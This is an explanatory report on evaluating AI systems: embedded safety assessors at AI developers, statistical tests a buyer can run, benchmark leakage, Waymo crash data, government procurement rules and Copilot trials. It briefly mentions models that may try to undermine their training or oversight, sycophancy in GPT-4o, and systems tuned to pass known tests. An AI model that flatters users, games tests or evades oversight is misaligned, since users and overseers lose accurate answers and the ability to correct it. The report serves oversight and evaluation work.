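In METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, without payment, and held around 15 interviews. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

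OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to publicly explain the limits of its access is an essential part of the agreement.

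Transluce's task is the most relevant to the GPT-4o failure. Over six weeks, its staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A reviewer doing that job in April 2025 might have noticed that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

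Other critics doubt that the assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR still concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. But these ties could affect its judgement in a less clear-cut case, and outsiders who cannot see the redacted evidence would struggle to tell.

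Gyges also objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank regulator can order a bank to change what it does. The powers that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for assessors are to investigate and publish. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

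The assessors' findings could still delay a release if they persuaded or embarrassed the company's managers, but only if they came in time. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 16 weeks later. A developer could ensure that the findings came before release by promising to wait for the assessors' report, although it would then have a strong reason to hurry the assessors.

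## How a buyer can measure an AI system before deploying it

A buyer such as the email company cannot place assessors in its supplier's offices, but it has thousands of real emails and records to check the answers against, which the supplier usually lacks. It can use these to learn most of what it needs to know within a couple of weeks, if it decides what to look for before it sees the product.

### Setting the standard

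The managers start by writing down what counts as a correct reply. They might require that the refund decision, amount and date match the customer's record and the company's policy, and that the reply deal with every request in the email. Then they work out the break-even error rate, which came to 22.7% in the earlier example.

Setting the standard early stops the managers from adjusting it to suit a product they like. A manager who was impressed by a demonstration, and then hears that a quarter of the replies are wrong, may decide that an error costs $10 instead of $15. That would raise the break-even error rate to 32%, and the system would pass. The lower cost might be right, but it is more believable if the managers chose it before they knew which decision it would support.

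A buyer should decide in advance how many replies to check and how many errors would lead them to reject the system. If they keep checking until the result looks good, they are likely to stop during a lucky run.

### Choosing and checking the emails

The company draws the test emails at random from those it recently received, because suppliers and enthusiastic volunteers tend to pick easy cases.

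A random sample contains few hard emails, so the company should draw extra ones and weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose one email in ten is hard because it contains several requests, a legal threat or an old complaint. The company checks the AI's replies to 100 ordinary emails and 100 hard ones, and finds errors in 20 of the ordinary replies and 70 of the hard ones. The overall error rate is 90% × 20% + 10% × 70%, or 25%. Dividing the 90 errors by the 200 replies would give 45%, which is too high because half the sample is hard emails.

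With separate figures, the managers could also choose to let the AI answer only the ordinary emails. At a 20% error rate, this would save $0.40 per email. But staff probably answer ordinary emails faster than hard ones. If an ordinary email costs $2.60 in wages instead of $3.00, the saving disappears.

Someone then removes signatures and anything else that shows who wrote each reply, shuffles the AI's replies with the ones staff sent to the same emails, and gives them all to experts to mark. This prevents the experts from favouring the AI or marking it down because it is an AI. The buyer can check that this worked by asking the experts afterwards to guess who wrote each reply. If they guess right much more than half the time, they could tell the replies apart, and their opinion of AI may have affected the marks.

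The experts need the customer's record open and as much time as they want. Wiles and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes for up to five documents, and the managers missed most of the errors. It also helps to have two experts mark some of the same replies separately. If they often disagree, the definition of a correct reply is too vague, and the company should fix it before going on.

Marking the staff's replies matters because the break-even rate depends on how often staff make errors. If staff got 10% wrong instead of the assumed 4%, the break-even rate would be 28.7%, and an AI with a 25% error rate would save the company $0.55 per email. Managers who know only the AI's error rate tend to compare it with perfection, or with their best employee. The staff replies should predate the announcement of the test, since people take more care when they know someone is marking their work.

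### How many cases to measure

If the experts find 25 errors in 100 AI replies, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 18% to 34%. That rules out the 8% the managers believed, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would save money, because the break-even rate of 22.7% is inside the interval.

| What the company wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| An AI with 25% errors is worse than the 8% believed | About 25 |
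| An AI with 15% errors beats break-even at 22.7% | About 170 |
| An AI with 25% errors is worse than break-even at 22.7% | About 2,000 |
| AI saves staff 20% of their time | About 63 in each group |
| AI saves staff 5% of their time | About 1,000 in each group |

For the error rates, these numbers give the company an 80% chance of reaching the conclusion if it is true, and about a 5% chance of reaching it by luck if the AI's error rate equals the comparison rate. With 170 replies, the company would accept the AI if the experts found no more than 29 errors. A system with a 25% error rate would pass about one time in a hundred.

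That calculation treats the staff's error rate as known. If the company measures that rate on the same emails, it needs about 210 emails instead of 170.

The managers can require the supplier's product to pass the 170-reply test and keep their staff if it fails. They don't have to check 2,000 replies before turning down the AI. A system that needs that many checks is close to break-even, so either decision would make little difference to the company's costs.

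The figures for time saved are for a company that wants AI to help its staff answer email. They assume that the time per email typically varies by 40% of the average (its standard deviation), and they use a two-sided test, which would also detect a slowdown. The number of emails needed in each group is about

15.7 × (variation ÷ saving)²

For a saving of 20%, that is 15.7 × (40 ÷ 20)², or 63 emails. A saving of 5%, a quarter as large, needs 16 times as many. A small pilot can therefore show that AI halves the time a task takes, but it provides almost no evidence about a gain of 5%.

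The emails also have to be independent of one another. They won't be if the company gives AI to some staff and not to others, because a fast worker will tend to answer every email quickly. Suppose each person answers 50 emails and 5% of the variation in time comes from differences between people. The company then needs about 3.45 times as many emails as it would if they were independent, or nearly 3,500 in each group to detect a 5% saving. That means about 70 people with AI and 70 without. A small team can avoid needing so many people by randomly deciding, for each email, whether the person answering it may use the AI.

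### Correcting an approval rate with seeded errors

Checking a reply takes nine times as long as reading it, so the managers may want to use the approvals they already have. They can do that if they know how often they approve correct replies (s) and wrong ones (f). Rearranging the earlier formula for the approval rate A gives the share of outputs that are correct:

q = (A − f) ÷ (s − f)

With A at 0.92, s at 0.95 and f at 0.83, q is 0.09 ÷ 0.12, or 0.75, so the formula recovers the true accuracy of 75% from an approval rate of 92%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that mark the work of other models, and shows that uncorrected ratings can be too high or too low. The managers' approval rate overstates the accuracy of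 any system that gets fewer than about 94% of replies right, and understates the accuracy of better ones.

The buyer can measure the missing numbers, f and s, by planting errors. Suppose experts have confirmed that 200 replies are correct. An employee spoils 100 of them, for example by changing the refund amount or deleting the answer to the customer's second question, and mixes all 200 into the managers' usual pile. If the managers approve 83 of the spoiled replies and 95 of the correct ones, f is 0.83 and s is 0.95. Somebody has to remove the spoiled replies before any reach a customer.

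The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the AI's own. If the employee planted crude mistakes and the managers approved only 40% of them, the formula would convert the same 92% approval rate into an accuracy of about 95%. Once the experts have found some of the AI's real errors, those are better to plant. Managers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, so it is best to spread the planted errors over several weeks.

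Even if the managers know s and f exactly, their approvals may contain too little information to estimate accuracy precisely. If they read 400 replies, the standard error of their approval rate is 1.4 percentage points. The formula divides this by s − f, which is only 0.12, so the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about 11 points. Their best estimate is 75%, but anything from 53% to 97% would be compatible with what they saw. If f were 0.40, the standard error would be under 4 points and the range would be 68% to 82%.

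The managers therefore learn less from approval as the AI's wrong answers become more pleasing. When f is 0.83, reading 400 replies takes more than two hours and gives about as much information as 15 expert checks, which take 45 minutes.

In practice s and f are estimates as well, and Lee and colleagues give a formula that allows for this:

standard error = √[A(1 − A)/n + q²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − q)²f(1 − f)/m₀] ÷ (s − f)

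Here n is the number of replies the managers review, m₁ is the number of known correct replies used to measure s, and m₀ is the number of known wrong replies used to measure f. With 400 reviews, 100 known correct replies and 100 known wrong ones, the standard error rises to 19 points when f is 0.83 and to 5 points when f is 0.40.

The values of s and f can differ between products, so a buyer needs to measure them for each one. Suppose the company measured f at 0.40 on a system that was 85% accurate, and then applied that figure to the system with convincing errors. The approval rates of 87% and 92% would give accuracy estimates of 85% and 95%, so the company would rate the second system ten points higher when it is actually ten points worse.

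*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. AI judges marked answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than approving at random. Using the same s and f for both models in biology led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, when s − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared values made the comparison worse than not correcting the ratings. A buyer who relies on this correction has to seed errors again for each new product and version.

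### Combining expert checks with cheap ratings

A safer way to use cheap ratings is to collect them for every reply and have experts check a random part. Suppose an AI judge passes 86% of 2,000 replies. Experts check 100 of these, chosen at random, and find 76 correct, while the judge had passed 88 of the same 100. The judge was slightly more favourable to those 100 than to the rest, so the company adjusts the experts' figure by the difference:

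76% + (86% − 88%) = 74%

Even if the judge is poor, the answer is still right on average because it is based on the experts' checks. The judge's ratings only make it more precise. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. Refined versions give a poor judge's ratings less weight.

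Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert checks a buyer can save. The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in the experts' verdicts that the cheap ratings can predict. However many cheap ratings the company collects, it needs at least

expert checks needed without cheap ratings × (1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.70, a company that would have needed 200 expert reviews still needs at least 60. In Kim's example, 65 expert reviews plus 2,000 AI ratings give the same precision as 200 expert reviews alone.

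The managers' approvals would reduce the number of checks much less. With f at 0.83, their R² is about 0.04, so even unlimited approvals would lower the number only from 200 to about 193. With f at 0.40, R² is about 0.37 and the minimum is about 126.

An AI judge may be no better than the managers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between models' answers. Those preferences don't establish which answer was correct, so a judge that matched them perfectly could still approve of convincing errors. A judge that sees only the email and the reply has the same information as the managers, so the company should also give it the customer's record and the refund policy.

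AI judges also do better on some parts of a task than on others. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects (1 is perfect agreement). Sending more of the expert checks to the parts where the judge is weak reduces the number of checks needed, but Kim found a reduction of at most about 13%, even when the judge was very good on one half of the task and very poor on the other.

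### Shadow running

In a shadow run, staff answer every email as usual while the AI drafts replies to the same emails, but nobody sends the drafts. Unlike a test on last month's emails, a shadow run can show what happens when the order database is slow, an attachment will not open or a product recall fills the inbox with a new kind of complaint. A month of drafts would cost $2,000.

Software can compare the AI's refund decisions with those of the staff, so that experts look mainly at the disagreements. If the AI is right 75% of the time and staff 96% of the time, and they never make the same mistake, they will agree on about 72% of emails, leaving 28% for the experts to examine. The experts should also check a random sample of the agreements, since staff and AI could both be following an outdated policy page.

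As with the bank's loans, some results depend on someone acting on the AI's output, so the email company cannot learn from shadow running how customers would react to the AI's replies.

### A randomised rollout

To find that out, the company has to let the AI answer some real customers, chosen at random, while staff answer the rest. It assigns each customer, rather than each email, to the AI or to staff, so that somebody who writes three times about one parcel always gets the same treatment. It then compares refunds, repeat emails and lost business in the two groups over the next two months. A quieter season or a change of policy would affect both groups equally.

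The comparison must include every customer randomly assigned to the AI, including those whose emails it passed on to staff. Otherwise, a system could score well by passing on every difficult email.

A rollout can also test the assumption that an error costs $15, which checking replies against records cannot do. If the AI makes 21 more errors per 100 emails than the staff do, and customers in the AI's group cost the company $6.30 more per email in refunds, repeat emails and lost sales, then each extra error costs about $30. The break-even rate would fall to 13.3%.

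A short trial can detect a large effect. If 10% of customers write again after a reply from staff and 20% after a reply from the AI, 200 customers in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take more than 3,800 in each group. The company keeps its staff throughout so it can stop the rollout the day something goes wrong.

### Testing again after an update

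When the supplier changes the model, the earlier results apply only to the old version. The company therefore keeps a private set of emails with known answers and tests each new version on them before customers see it.

Testing both versions on the same emails makes the comparison more precise. If an update corrects 30 of 200 replies but introduces errors in 10 that used to be right, the error rate falls by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With a separate sample of 200 for each version, the margin would be about 8 points. The 10 new errors are also worth examining closely because they may share a cause, such as a new habit of offering refunds after the deadline.

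A fixed set of test emails goes out of date as products and policies change, so each retest should include some new ones. By retesting, a company that turned down a system with a 25% error rate could learn within a day or two that the new version gets only 5% wrong.

### Why public benchmark scores are not enough

A supplier may offer a benchmark score instead, but that score comes from somebody else's cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that 27% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is at hand. According to *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), only about 30% of benchmarks test systems in realistic simulations or conditions like those in the field.

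Even a carefully built test can leave out what matters most to a buyer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that public coding tests usually use tasks that an outsider can reconstruct from a project's public files. A company's programming may also involve private software, half-finished requirements, emergencies, and changes whose value appears only weeks later. A firm can turn records of its own work into repeatable tests, but these may not represent the work of another firm, or even another department.

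Most scores also count every error equally. A reply that misspells a customer's name would lose one mark, and so would a reply that promises a refund of $4,800 instead of $48. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks for marking answers only as right or wrong and for ignoring how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

Developers may also have trained a model on the test, or on tasks very like it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a test made by slightly changing the requirements or starting code of tasks from an existing coding benchmark. On the 89 tasks the two tests share, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the changed versions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, which could explain part of the drop. But a buyer's own tasks will differ from the benchmark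 much more than the changed versions do.

Kimi was still ahead of DeepSeek on the changed tasks, so benchmarks can help a company narrow twenty products to three, which it can then test on its own emails. The company cannot determine from benchmarks whether any of the three would beat a break-even rate of 22.7%. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that developers and buyers seldom check benchmarks against the real outcomes they are supposed to represent.

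### Waymo and the human baseline

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published one of the most detailed comparisons between an AI and the people it replaces. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the total distance.

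Waymo uses a different human baseline for each city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. If it had compared its Phoenix cars with San Francisco's drivers, the cars would have appeared 92% safer instead of 71%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records. That assumption favors Waymo, but without it the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

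Waymo has an interest in the result of its own comparison with human drivers, but it uses public crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* covers an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Both comparisons are far stronger evidence than a smooth ride in a demonstration car.

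However, neither Waymo's 82% nor its human baseline covers freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, then paused it nationwide, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

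The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because a system can be much safer than people on city streets and still handle freeway construction badly. A comparison on city streets doesn't measure how the system handles freeway construction. A buyer can make the similar mistake of testing an AI on refund requests and then letting it answer warranty claims.

An average error rate can also hide a mistake the AI keeps making. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software and can all misread it. If warranty claims were 5% of the email company's emails and the AI got every one wrong, its overall error rate could still be 8%. The experts should therefore sort the errors by topic as well as count them.

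Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on May 18. KQED reports that restrictions and corrective action followed, but the November incidents show that they did not solve the problem. After a supplier fixes a fault, the buyer needs to test the system on many new examples of the situation that caused it, since a general retest might not include any.

### Cost, refusals, rare errors and tuned systems

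Checking both the AI's and the staff's replies to 210 emails would take about 21 hours at three minutes per reply. At $40 an hour, that is $840, or about what the company would lose in a week by deploying the system with a 25% error rate. When the checks require expensive experts, such as doctors or lawyers, combining them with cheap ratings reduces the bill. A smaller test is enough when errors cost less. If an error cost only $5, the break-even error rate would be 60%, and about 15 checks would usually be enough to show that a system with a 25% error rate was worth having.

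Comparing work with and without AI becomes harder once people depend on it, as METR found when programmers withheld tasks from its second trial. METR suggests shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It also considers assigning each person to work either always with AI or always without it, which stops people from holding back particular tasks but may make more of them refuse to take part. An employer has an advantage over METR because it assigns the work. It can also introduce a tool in stages and choose at random who gets it first, so nobody has to give up something they already use. If staff already have an AI tool, the useful comparison may be between that tool and the new one.

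Rare, severe errors are harder to measure. Suppose one reply in 1,000 reveals another customer's address, and each such error costs the company $2,000. This adds $2 to the average cost of an email, which is nearly all of the $2.20 the managers hoped to save. A sample of 170 replies would contain no such error 84% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would have to check about 3,000 replies and find none.

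A company can learn more about a particular failure from a few hundred emails written to provoke it, such as emails whose senders pretend to be another customer. These tests show whether the failure can happen, but not how often it will. The company can also limit the damage by denying the AI access to other customers' records and requiring a person to approve refunds above $100. Such limits work even against errors that nobody thought to test for.

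Suppliers may tune a system to a test if they know what is in it, so the company should keep its test emails and their answers private and draw a new sample after the supplier delivers the final version. It can also change details in some old emails, as MaxxBench does with coding tasks. If the AI correctly handles a kettle returned after 29 days but gives the same answer for one returned after 31, it has probably learned the example but not the 30-day rule.

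## Procurement rules and contracts

The email company doesn't have to test an AI system before buying it. Public bodies have to follow purchasing rules, which could make such tests routine, but many of these rules only require documents from the supplier. A supplier can truthfully describe how it trained a model, protects data and restricts use, and the system may still get a quarter of the buyer's emails wrong.

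### American rules

The main US federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending. In memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The memo applies to contracts that agencies advertised from September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date.

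An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in real use, and the supplier should not have access to it. The agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must monitor them closely and, if feasible, get enough detail to reproduce the results.

The wording is weaker for what happens after the purchase:

| Subject | Wording in M-25-22 |
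|---|---|
| Testing proposals before choosing one | Required where practicable |
| Contract terms that let the agency monitor performance | Required |
| Performance standards for new versions, with a return to the old version if they fail | Encouraged |
| Notice before the supplier adds AI features | Agencies "should consider" it |
| Criteria for ending use | Recommended where practicable |

M-25-22 sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to compare a system with their current process before they buy it. An agency could arguably comply by testing a system on ten easy cases. The memo also exempts common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memo would probably cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which customers buy for its AI, but not AI features that arrive in a routine update to office software.

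A companion memo, M-25-21, is stricter about "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety, or access to housing and credit. Agencies must test such systems before using them. According to the National Law Review, they must also stop or pause using any that don't meet the minimum requirements. If they waive a requirement, they must publish their reasons.

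A White House list of OMB memos up to June 24, 2026, contains no obvious replacement for either one. It does include OMB's newer memo on AI purchases, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must add two principles to new contracts, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Truth-seeking includes giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, which an agency could measure with its own questions. However, the minimum it must request from a supplier is mostly paperwork, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, plus a way for users to report bad answers.

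In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft clause for all its contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft covered performance standards and changes to systems, among other things, and would have overridden suppliers' own terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA substantially revised the clause after industry objected, according to the same law firm's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

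The June version focuses on protecting government data that large language models process, so an agency could comply with every safeguard without learning how often the model is right. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) calls it a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes it as a request for comments before formal rulemaking. Either way, it was not yet binding.

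Agencies can also get help with testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework includes measurement as one of four main functions, but leaves each organisation to choose its own tests and pass marks. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers. This makes models easier to compare, but agencies still need cases with known answers to measure accuracy.

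### European and British rules, and the IEEE standard

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI are voluntary. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Buyer and supplier can specify in an annex how accurate the system should be and how to measure it. But the clauses don't cover acceptance or payment, so the buyer has to write its own terms for what happens if the system is less accurate than specified.

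IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard published in 2025 by an international engineering association, sets out a process for buying AI. The buyer defines its problem, evaluates the supplier and the proposed system, negotiates the contract and monitors the results. Evaluating the system separately from the supplier is useful because a reputable company can sell a product that doesn't suit the task. The buyer still has to decide how well the system must perform.

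In the UK, a procurement policy note suggests questions public buyers can ask suppliers about whether they used AI to write their bids or will use it to deliver the service. The answers disclose the use of AI but don't measure how well it works. Separate government guidance on evaluating AI recommends comparison groups, but buyers don't have to carry out such an evaluation before purchasing. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that departments typically assess value for money through their internal processes for awarding contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025).

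### Government trials of Copilot

The UK's cross-government trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 employees in 12 organisations from September 30 to December 31, 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, in which 7,115 users chose a range for their average daily saving. The researchers averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top range, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes.

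The survey's lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so nobody could report losing time to Copilot. This probably made little difference, because even if the 17% who noticed no clear saving had each lost 20 minutes a day, the average would have fallen only from 26 minutes to about 22. Non-respondents could matter more. If they had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is pessimistic, since about 80% of licence holders were using Copilot in any given month.

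It is less certain whether people can estimate their own savings. The Government Digital Service advised readers to consider other research on how reliable self-reported figures are. A minister nevertheless described the methodology as "robust" in a statement to the UK Parliament (2025).

The Department for Business and Trade also observed staff at work, comparing six Copilot users with five colleagues in similar jobs. The Copilot users made slides faster but much less accurately, which raises doubts about some of the cross-government advice. Survey respondents estimated that Copilot saved them 19 minutes on presentations, and the Government Digital Service suggested that training people to use it more for slides could save more time.

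Licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, according to usage records. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have had to save about 23 minutes per action. That is plausible for summarising a long report but not for writing an email, where staff estimated a saving of about 12 minutes.

When the department published its evaluation in August 2025, it was still assessing whether Copilot was worth the money. It spent £4.8 million on Microsoft licences between December 2024 and November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2025). That figure covers all Microsoft software, so it doesn't show how much Copilot the department bought after the trial.

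Two other departments improved on the survey design by adding a comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 staff without licences. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and keenness on AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the department had no data from before the trial, so the adjustment may not have removed all the differences between the groups.

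The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about an hour a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

| Trial | Comparison | Estimated saving per working day |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | None published | 43 minutes |
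| Cross-government | None | 26 minutes |
| Work and Pensions | Staff without licences, adjusted for known differences | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | Random allocation of licences | 12 minutes |

Trials with stronger comparisons gave smaller estimates, but this pattern is only suggestive because the trials covered different jobs and HMRC made extra adjustments. All four also relied on staff's own reports, and random allocation doesn't correct for people overestimating their own speed.

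*HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that HMRC began its rollout in October 2025 with 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. The decision followed a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year. If that projection was for 50,000 people, each would save 40 hours a year, or a little under an hour a week, which is close to the result of the randomised trial. By April 2026, HMRC was rolling out 29,000 licences and preparing to switch on Copilot's agents, according to *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026). The trial's time savings do not show how well those agents will perform.

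### The NHS purchase

In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Copilot for 505,000 people and cited an average saving of 43 minutes a day. The UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* had given the same figure in October 2025, from a trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations. Staff reported these savings themselves, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings*. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reports that the deal was worth about £120 million and that the NHS had not published its method.

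The government estimated that a full rollout would save up to 400,000 hours a month and based its financial estimate on 100,000 users. These projections are hard to reconcile, because if 100,000 people each saved 43 minutes a day, they would save about 1.4 million hours a month.

Some of the 400,000 hours also appear to be assumed rather than measured. The UK government projected savings of 83,333 hours a month on notes for about a million online meetings, which is exactly five minutes per meeting. It projected another 271,000 hours from summarising long email chains, based on 10.3 million emails a month. If one email in ten needed a summary, each summary would have to save about 16 minutes.

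The purchase could still be a good one because the licences were cheap, at about £238 each (£120 million for 505,000 people). If an hour of staff time is worth £25, a licence pays for itself once it frees about ten useful hours, or less than three minutes per working day over a year. The licences would therefore pay for themselves whether the true saving was 43 minutes or 12, but the NHS still needed to know how often Copilot makes mistakes in clinical documents, because a wrong dose in a summary could cost far more than a licence.

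Australia's federal Copilot trial shows how a large survey can look more conclusive than it is. The trial distributed nearly 5,765 licences across 56 agencies and collected the views of over 2,000 participants. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* reports that this sample gave its percentages a margin of error within five points. That margin describes how precisely the survey measured participants' opinions, not how accurate those opinions were.

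### Contract terms that enforce measurement

A test is of little use once a company has committed to paying for three years. Before signing, the email company needs to agree with its supplier on what will happen if the system fails.

The company can start with an acceptance test on emails the supplier has not seen. Under the standard in the previous section, experts check 170 replies and the system passes if they find at most 29 errors. The contract should define a correct reply and name somebody to settle disputes about the marking. A supplier will reasonably want another chance after fixing a fault, since even a system with a 15% error rate fails this test about one time in five. But a system with a 25% error rate has about a 1% chance of passing each time, so ten attempts would give it a nearly 10% chance of passing at least once. The company could allow one retest, using new emails.

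Staged payment gives the supplier a reason to pass the acceptance test. If setting up the system costs $12,000, the company might pay $4,000 on delivery, $4,000 when the system passes the test, and $4,000 after three months of satisfactory results with real customers.

The right to stop quickly is worth more to the company than compensation. The supplier receives $2,000 a month, while an error rate of 25% instead of the expected 8% costs the company an extra $25,500 a month. A full refund of the monthly charge would cover less than a tenth of that, and few suppliers would accept liability so far above their fees.

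The company can use that right only if it notices the problem, so it needs logs of each email, the reply, the model version, the customer records the AI consulted and whether the AI passed the case to staff. With these, it can draw a random sample every month and trace later complaints to the replies that caused them. It should also check that the contract lets it share test results, because some software licences restrict this. Vought requires federal contracts to let agencies disclose results internally, but this doesn't guarantee that an agency can warn other buyers.

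A supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name or price. The buyer could ask for 30 days' notice, access to the new version for testing, and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails. A supplier that rents the model may not be able to promise this if the developer plans to retire the old version, unless the supplier has matching terms with the developer. GSA's June draft takes a similar approach to data protection. Letson and colleagues explain that its requirements extend to developers and service providers that have no direct contract with the government.

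Finally, the company needs to be able to leave the contract. M-25-22 recommends protections such as transferring data in a usable form and avoiding minimum spending requirements. The email company would also need people to answer its emails as soon as the contract ends. If it has dismissed its whole team, a right to cancel on 30 days' notice gives it 30 days to recruit and train a new one.

### Paying for each resolved case

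Some suppliers charge only when their AI resolves a case. In 2025, for example, the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each customer question that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. A question counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped, or left without asking for more help.

This gives suppliers a better incentive than a fee per email, because they earn nothing when the AI obviously fails. But a customer who leaves may have received a correct answer, believed a wrong one, or given up.

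Suppose the email company pays $1 per resolved email, and an email counts as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within three days. The AI gets 75% of replies right. After a correct reply, 95% of customers stay silent. After a wrong one, 80% do, because many are still waiting for a promised refund. On 10,000 emails, the supplier can charge for

10,000 × (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 9,125 cases

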